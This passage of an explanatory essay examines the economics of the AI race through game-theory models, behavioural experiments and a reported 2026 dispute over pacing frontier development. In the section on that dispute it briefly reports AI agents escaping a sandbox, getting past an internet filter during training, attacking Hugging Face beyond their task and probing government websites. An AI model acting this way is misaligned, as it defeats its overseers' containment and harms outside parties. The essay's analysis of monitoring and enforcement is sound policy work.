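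Such a deal wouldn't necessarily make the competition much longer. With the numbers in the example, a leader doing research alone reaches transformative AI after 25 periods on average. Two racing states have the same chance of reaching it in each period when one is ahead, and a higher chance only when they are level. Even if they stayed level throughout, they would need about 16 periods. The deal has a larger effect on safety, because it halves the expected damage from accidents in each period.

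Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as one way of sharing technology. In the deal they model, the laggard receives the leader's finished discoveries and stops its own research. Trump's remark about Blackwell resembles this deal in that the leader would pass on older technology as it moved ahead. But China has not offered to give up any research in return, and it could use the chips to do more research.

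Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. International inspectors check that they keep the promise. Even so, some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. A similar deal that gave China chips in return for restraint would need some way to see how China used them. In the model, though, a deal can survive secret research if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm.

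*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster as well as lower it, depending partly on whether those capabilities turn out to be far apart.

Nobody knows whether a lag of four to eight months corresponds to one discovery in the model or to three, so Washington can't use the model to decide how many chips to sell. But in the model, a deal requires China to value American technology more than its own attempt to win the race. China doesn't seem to, since Beijing left 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong while Chinese companies were short of computing power.

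## Whether a developer gains by leaving the race undecided

Nvidia can sell chips to whoever wins the AI race, but a developer may win or lose. Its end payoff W is therefore the average of what winning and losing are worth, weighted by its chances of each. Suppose winning is worth 300 and losing 20. A favourite with a 60 per cent chance of winning has an end payoff of 188, and an outsider with a 10 per cent chance has an end payoff of 48. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the favourite would prefer a later end only if it earned more than 18.8 a year during the race, while the outsider would need to earn more than 4.8.

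This test doesn't require a guess at W if the company's market value is known. The value V of a position always lies between f/r and W, so f/r exceeds W exactly when it exceeds V. The shares that Amazon and Google will hold after Anthropic's planned listing imply that the whole company is worth roughly $950 billion. With r at 10 per cent, Anthropic would gain from a longer race only if it earned more than $95 billion a year after costs during the race. It reportedly owes SpaceX, Google and Amazon an average of about $42 billion a year for computing power, so its annual sales would have to exceed $137 billion even if it had no other costs.

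This estimate is rough because it uses a planned share price, and investors may be paying for expected growth. If f and W both grew by 5 per cent a year, the threshold would fall to about $48 billion. The annualised sales figures that developers announce don't settle the question either, because they scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year and leave out costs.

SpaceX's flow payoff is unusual for a developer because it includes the rent that rivals pay for computing power. If its own Grok models won the race, SpaceX might lose those customers.

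### Waiting together and waiting alone

A developer that would like the race to last may still have no reason to slow down, because its rivals could overtake it. Gan's model can be used to compare slowing down alone with slowing down together, although it leaves out what laboratories earn from customers. With his figures, each month of lead over a rival raises a laboratory's odds against that rival by about 8 per cent. If all three laboratories take a month longer, each loses only the interest on its end payoff, or 0.25 per cent. If one laboratory alone takes a month longer, it also becomes less likely to win, and its loss rises to 2.75 per cent.

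A laboratory with an end payoff of $1 trillion would want everyone to wait if it made a profit of at least $2.5 billion a month from customers. It would need eleven times as much, $27.5 billion a month, to wait alone. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the smaller risk of disaster. A supplier has no such gap between thresholds because it isn't competing and so can't lose the race.

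### A race that only disaster can end

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, make the opposite assumptions to Gan. Developers earn money during the race, and nobody can win it. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level safety research has reached. Once the more advanced firm exceeds that level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

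A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns a profit of

e^(αA − βB).

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since development costs nothing and α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the two are level and exactly as advanced as safety research allows. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means keeping to the speed of safety research. If the yearly disaster rate λ is the same however far ahead of safety they are, each unit of today's profit is worth

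1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Racing makes profits grow faster but adds the risk of losing them. If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so each firm is 16 per cent better off if both pace. These values are close to one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

The firms do better by pacing than by racing whenever λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Below that level they race despite the danger. Both want their profits to last, because the only possible ending is worth nothing to them, but racing brings that ending sooner. A developer's wish for a long race is therefore weak evidence that it will do anything to prolong the race.

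When the disaster rate λ is above 0.5, the firms can pace, but they may also get stuck racing. Suppose one firm leads by 0.1 and considers slowing to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. If both then pace, its position is worth 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its position is worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing all along. Racing stops being self-enforcing only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. Faster safety research, meaning a higher g, lowers both thresholds. With g = 0.8 they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a disaster rate of 0.9 would rule out a permanent race.

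In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to let it. With these numbers, the leader waits if its lead is less than 0.29. If its lead is 0.29 or more, it keeps racing forever, which makes cooperation impossible. At a lead of 0.29, the leader earns 2.4 times its rival's profit.

### Racing before anyone notices

In practice, a firm can hide what it has built, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. A model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) during the lag, before its rival starts racing too. After that, both advance at the same speed, so the first firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

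With the numbers above, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

Without a lag this is 0.345, the value of racing from a tie. It rises to 0.400, the value of pacing, when L reaches 0.61. At any longer lag each firm would do better to cheat, so neither can rely on the other. The longest lag that the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger:

| Disaster rate λ | Value of racing | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
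|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Pacing never holds |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | Any lag |

These results illustrate Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4. If the danger is small, pacing fails even when each firm would soon notice the other cheating. If the danger is large enough, each firm keeps to the slow pace without any threat of retaliation, because cheating would be too dangerous for the firm that did it. Monitoring matters only between these extremes, where an outside evaluator working inside each company could make pacing possible by shortening the time it takes to detect cheating. The evaluator couldn't ensure that the firms choose pacing, since racing remains an equilibrium no matter how quickly cheating is detected.

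The longest tolerable lag of 0.61 units of time doesn't give a reliable figure in months for today's developers. If r = 3 stands for a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years, so the lag is 18 years and the disaster rate is 3 per cent a year. But profits then grow by only about 3 per cent a year, even when both firms race. The model needs profits to grow more slowly than firms discount them, so it can't describe an industry whose sales keep doubling every year. It also has only two firms, and a third that started from behind might not join their arrangement.

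### Each would rather stop second

In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops developing can never start again, and that the danger comes from building more advanced technology, not from using what exists. A firm that stops can therefore keep earning from its current products, and the danger disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm continues as long as another year of development would raise its profit by a larger percentage than the yearly chance of disaster. Suppose two firms divide a market by the rule from the arms dealer example, so that a firm with t₁ years of development gets (1 + t₁)/(2 + t₁ + t₂) of it, and the disaster rate is 10 per cent a year. If its rival had done no development, a firm would stop after 1.7 years. If the firms were level and each thought the other was about to stop, they would continue for 4 years. Fudenberg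 and Koh prove that when each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, the more advanced firm always stops between these two points. By then the chance of disaster has reached between 16 and 33 per cent. If the firms stop together, each has half the market, as it did at the start.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. Faster news prevents this but leads each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, because the firm that stops second keeps a small lead permanently. The race then becomes a war of attrition, and a developer that sincerely wants a halt may stall in talks about one.

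The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race to disaster, and if it is weak, they almost always stop. When it is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other. Better monitoring helps again once detection is fast enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it does not make things worse at first, because a firm can resume racing if its rival cheats and so risks less by going slowly.

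### Why a firm may want rules for everyone

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms may even keep racing when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway.

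Suppose a firm gains 100 from winning and loses 200 in a catastrophe. If only its rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, so the firm expects to lose 80. If both race, the chance rises to 50 per cent, but each firm has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so each expects to lose 75. A firm whose rival is racing therefore joins. Both would be better off if neither raced, so both would welcome a rule that stopped them.

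According to UChicago Harris, this could explain why some leaders of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. The model also suggests that if one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. In his calibration, when one of three laboratories cuts its research from half of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if the same limit applied to all three. Rivals may speed up in response to a small cut if the prize for winning isn't large enough. With four laboratories, the prize has to be worth more than eight times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins to rule this out.

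A common limit could also be profitable for developers. Under Gan's best common rule, the share of computing power left for customers rises from 45 to about 95 per cent during a much longer race. If Gan counted the resulting revenue, the laboratories would prefer an even slower pace, unless so much extra supply pushed prices down. A developer's support for common rules is therefore weak evidence of its motives, because it could sign the same proposal out of worry about catastrophe or to gain more years of sales.

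### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, in a simple race. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

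| Own choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

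Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. The payoffs may explain part of this. In a race of nine rounds, a player who chose unsafe development once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize. The chance of a setback would be 7 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 10 per cent in the 90 per cent group, a small difference that gives players little reason to behave differently.

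The finding in the title comes from a later search through the data. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step ahead. The rival's last move is a better predictor, with the odds of an unsafe choice almost twice as high if the rival had just been unsafe.

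Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players who fell behind may have felt pressure to catch up. These players also had less to fear from unsafe development. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra points at no risk. A real developer that had fallen behind would still face the consequences if its system caused a catastrophe.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

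| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The people also varied more in how they played than GPT-5-nano did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). When the instructions described its executive as willing to take risks, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

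It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 per cent. The results describe how particular models behaved under particular instructions, and do not indicate what the companies that built them would do.

Neither experiment tests whether contestants prolong a race. Players could move faster, but they couldn't affect when the race ended, because each round after the fifth had a 20 per cent chance of being the last whatever they did. They also had little reason to want more rounds, since a round was worth at most 2.4 points and the prize was worth 100. An experiment on prolonging would need larger payments per round and a finish line that players could choose to reach earlier or later.

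### The race as an argument against regulation

A developer can also profit if officials fear that a foreign rival might win the race, because they may then spare domestic companies rules that would slow those companies down. The money saved is part of the developer's flow payoff. The savings would probably end with the race, because a company that had clearly won could no longer warn that regulation would let a rival win.

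Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't become law. Supporters said that without the ban the United States would lose to China.

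Abiri argues that giving up safety for speed would fail even by its own standard, because it requires a lasting lead, and the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He thinks the argument for this trade survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. But the shrinking gap also helps the companies' case, because it makes the fear of losing more believable.

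The submissions show that the companies used the race to argue about policy and that they stood to gain, but the companies may have believed what they wrote, and they may also be right. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In the situation it calls Preemption, which is most likely when the two are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome, and a state that paused would lose. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the case for racing.

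A simplified version shows how much a state's choice depends on its beliefs. Suppose victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, the two states are level, and a state that races always beats one that pauses, but racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the damage a catastrophe would do. It will race unless it thinks that damage would be more than 2.3 times the value of victory. If defeat were worth 0.6 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 0.33 times. A company that persuades its government that second place is worthless can therefore turn a possible pause into a race, whether or not it believes its own warning.

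One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether a company would accept a limit that also bound its rivals. A company that fears losing should be willing to accept one if it trusts the enforcement, while a company that mainly wants to avoid regulation should not. Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if everyone did, and Fudenberg and Koh report such statements from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These statements commit the companies to little while there is no enforceable limit for them to accept.

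### Leader, close follower and laggard

In another invented example, winning is still worth 300 and losing is still worth 20. Someone wins at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A negotiated stop would save each developer 2 a year more in research spending than the developer would lose in future growth.

| | Leader | Close follower | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 60% | 30% | 10% |
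| Yearly earnings after costs | 13 | 12 | −4 |
| Value if the race never ended | 130 | 120 | −40 |
| Average payoff once somebody wins | 188 | 104 | 48 |
| Value of its position today | 168.7 | 109.3 | 18.7 |
| Value of a negotiated stop | 150 | 140 | 0 (it closes) |
| Does it gain if victory comes later? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it gain from a stop? | No | Yes | No |

The close follower has the most to gain from delay. It makes a profit but will probably lose the race, so it would prefer the race to be decided later and would gladly sign an agreement to stop. Yet it is the developer least likely to slow down on its own. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it catches up, and Roussel and colleagues describe a case where the leading state pauses while the other continues.

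The leader wants to win soon, but the risk of disaster can make it prefer a stop. If a disaster that left everyone with nothing could occur at a rate of 0.05 a year, the leader's position would be worth only 144.6, so it would prefer a stop worth 150. It would still prefer the race to end early rather than late if the odds of each ending stayed the same.

A laggard that loses money each year gains from delay only if it can use the time to catch up. If the race lasted ten years on average instead of five, its chance of winning would have to rise from 10 to just over 20 per cent to make up for the extra losses. It would also need investors willing to cover those losses for longer. It has no reason to agree to a halt that keeps every developer in its current position, but it might support a limit that held back only the leaders. If it had a profitable business instead, it would want delay more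 than the close follower does, because it is less likely to win.

For most developers, a financial collapse would be worse than the present race. A developer rich enough to survive without outside money might be an exception, because it could end up with fewer rivals and cheaper chips.

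## The dispute of 2026 over slowing the frontier

In the second half of 2026, the heads of some AI companies asked governments for limits that would bind every developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused work on new models. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia for most of this time, wanted the industry to move as fast as it could. Nvidia earns more by selling more chips, while a developer that may lose the race can gain from a limit that also binds its rivals. The dispute therefore gives some idea of how far people's positions follow their incentives.

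### From the July letter to Altman's reply

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research. It argued that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they didn't ask for an immediate one.

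Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists employees of the compute suppliers Microsoft and Amazon among the workers, alongside employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

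Three weeks later OpenAI announced a pause of its own. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

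Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer, although the attack had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

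His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't by itself cause one.

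Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". But Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

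By 25 September OpenAI had again paused training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer.

### Huang on speed

In July Huang told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). He then made three statements about speed that at first seem to conflict.

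Huang made the earliest of his statements in August, when he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Dina also reports on Huang's appearance at the All-In Summit, where Trump telephoned him onstage and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't use that word, but he said apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science.

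In September, CBS News asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang whether AI progress should slow down and how that might affect competition with China. He answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, and he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

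In October a Bloomberg interviewer in London asked Nvidia's chief executive whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. He said that he would talk to the company first and that there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge what its customers did with its chips. He still thought people were too worried about AI safety.

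The three statements look more consistent if one asks what each would cost Nvidia while chips are scarce:

| Who slows down | Huang's view | Effect on Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| One developer that feels out of control | It should pause or pace itself | None, because others want its chips |
| The whole industry | It should go as fast as it can | A loss if demand falls below supply |
| One developer of unsafe AI | Nvidia would stop supplying it | None, because others want its chips |

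Huang opposed only the kind of slowdown that could reduce Nvidia's sales. But someone with no shares in Nvidia could hold the same three views if they thought AI was generally safe and a few companies were careless.

Even an industry-wide slowdown might not cost Nvidia much at first. If Nvidia can meet only about 85 per cent of demand next year, and AI laboratories account for a quarter of that demand, the laboratories would have to cut their orders by 60 per cent before Nvidia ran out of other buyers. But cloud companies and governments might also order less in a slower race, and Nvidia would still have to meet its supply commitments.

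### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

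The work will now start in January instead of November. Amodei said that the delay did not result from a security incident and had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

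The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, thinks the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own rule is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule would add 12 weeks in total. The law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

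The six-week delay could be more expensive. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, a laboratory that takes a month longer while its rivals do not loses 2.75 per cent of its end payoff. If that payoff is $1 trillion, six weeks would cost about $38 billion. The true cost is lower if Anthropic can make up some of the time later, or if it would have needed to do the security work anyway.

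The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, doubts that the delay amounts to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins, and the company kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its listing. The post concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors.

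Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. This doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost nothing. They could have read about the delay in October, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

### Interest, belief or a protected lead

Financial interest would explain Huang's statements more easily than the developers'. A stop by all developers suits a profitable company close behind the leader better than the leader itself, which normally wants to finish the race soon. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, so one of them was presumably ahead, yet both called for pacing. A leader has a financial reason to call for pacing only if it fears a disaster or expects to keep its lead in a slower race.

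Musk has reasons both to support a slowdown and to oppose one, and his three words of support don't commit him to either position. SpaceX might earn less rent from Anthropic if the race slowed, but a limit on the leading developers would give its Grok models time to catch up.

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to want a pause. When Altman raised the idea with his staff in September, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. Pausing training could free chips to serve paying customers, which could have made a pause cheaper for OpenAI, or even profitable, though nothing shows that it paused for this reason. Both of its pauses followed security failures, and a company that can't contain its own agents may have to stop regardless of its beliefs or interests. These pauses are therefore weaker evidence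 of motive than Anthropic's delay, which Amodei says no incident prompted.

Belief explains much of what Amodei has said. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that the events of the summer changed his mind. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage. In October Amodei wrote that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, Tech Trenches reports. Altman said that wanting limits on superintelligence was "not a natural position" for him, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Such a statement is easy to make, but it is an unusual way to promote a company that sells AI.

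Huang may be just as sincere. He dismissed the risk of catastrophe in July, August, September and October. But his belief also serves his interests, and one can't tell which motivates him until the two conflict. Nvidia's gift of $250 million to British research on AI safety is a weak test of his sincerity. Nvidia earned that much in about eight hours in the quarter to October, and the gift will be made over five years as time on advanced computers, which use the kind of chips Nvidia sells. Still, Nvidia didn't have to pay for research into controlling AI agents, and the gift is consistent with Huang's view that better monitoring will make AI safe.

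Huang himself suspected that developers want rules that protect their lead. He has a point about foreign competition. Amodei wants to keep the limits on chip exports to China and to stop rivals from training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic also did not sign a July industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Anthropic answered that it had never advocated banning them. Open-weight models are among the cheapest substitutes for what Anthropic sells, and many are Chinese.

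At home, the proposals would do less to protect a developer's lead. Lawfare reports that some safety rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a rival that is still behind could follow the same rule and use its models immediately. A law written the same way would shrink the leader's advantage.

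Anthropic has also moved towards stricter rules for itself. In June its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law should replace state laws on the safety matters it covered. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company seeking protection from regulation would be unlikely to support letting states add more.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI said that it didn't want a race with only one winner, and that shared standards should keep cautious companies from falling behind. A chip seller could also say that it didn't want only one winner. A company that feared losing might gain from making this argument, while a leader that expected to win soon would gain little.

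### Did the pauses reduce orders for chips?

Nvidia's published figures aren't enough to answer this question. Its revenue doubled in the quarter that included OpenAI's August and September pauses, but it doesn't report sales to individual laboratories. And in a shortage, another customer would have taken any chips that OpenAI turned down.

A short pause may not affect chip orders, since the laboratory keeps its chips and can use them for customers or safety research. On 6 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Huang wrote on X that artificial general intelligence had arrived in the form of GPT-6 Astra, and that 400,000 more Nvidia chips were coming online. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*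 (2026). So OpenAI's computing capacity was still growing while its chief scientist argued for going more slowly.

Anthropic's delay began after Nvidia's October quarter had ended, and it wouldn't have reduced Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Finding out whether a pause had cost suppliers anything would require comparing a laboratory's orders and delivery dates before and after the pause.

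### Suppliers as enforcers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A government that wanted to do this would have to know who was about to build such a system and be able to stop them. It can't measure a model's capability before the model exists, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and the companies that sell or rent them know who the large customers are.

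*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, argued that cloud companies could keep records of their large customers, verify what those customers were doing and act against any that broke the rules. The November export rule on rented computing power already depends in a similar way on what suppliers know about their customers.

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. A chip maker can refuse new orders, but this form of enforcement works more slowly because the customer keeps the chips it has already bought.

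Both would have a conflict of interest. Suppose a customer that brings its supplier a profit of 15 a year breaks a limit on training. If chips are plentiful, reporting the customer costs the supplier 15. If the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering that the supplier kept quiet, the fine must exceed 150 to make silence unprofitable. The supplier loses even more by reporting if it owns part of the customer, as Nvidia does after investing $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

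During a shortage, a supplier loses nothing by cutting off a developer that breaks a limit, because another developer will take the chips. But the total computing power in the race then stays the same, so the cutoff may not slow the race at all. A supplier paid by volume will therefore enforce a limit most willingly when doing so doesn't reduce the number of chips in use. Huang said he would cut off a developer in that situation.

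Cloud companies that compete with their customers could have the opposite bias, because a safety rule would give them a respectable reason to shut out a rival. OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX over Cursor showed how hard it is to tell whether a company is acting out of concern about a customer's conduct or for commercial advantage.

A legal duty would work better if the supplier only had to report how much computing power its customers used, while a public authority decided whom to cut off. Outside audits would make the duty easier to enforce. If auditors raised the chance of catching a supplier that failed to report from 10 to 50 per cent, a fine of just over 30 would be enough in the example above.

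In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. But third-party evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Under Anthropic's June proposal, each developer would hire its own evaluator, who might worry that being strict would lose them the job. Instead, a regulator could assign the evaluators, and a levy on all developers could pay them.

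Evaluators also need enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have done well to let them in, but that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that testing and auditing will achieve much unless failing has consequences.

Compensation could remove a supplier's reason to keep quiet. In the example, a payment of 15 would cover what the supplier loses by cutting off a customer when chips are plentiful. During a shortage, the same payment would be pure profit and would give the supplier a reason to accuse innocent customers. The amount would therefore have to depend on whether the supplier could resell the chips.

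None of these remedies would cover a developer that supplies itself. If Google were an enforcer, it would have to report on its own laboratory and perhaps cut it off.
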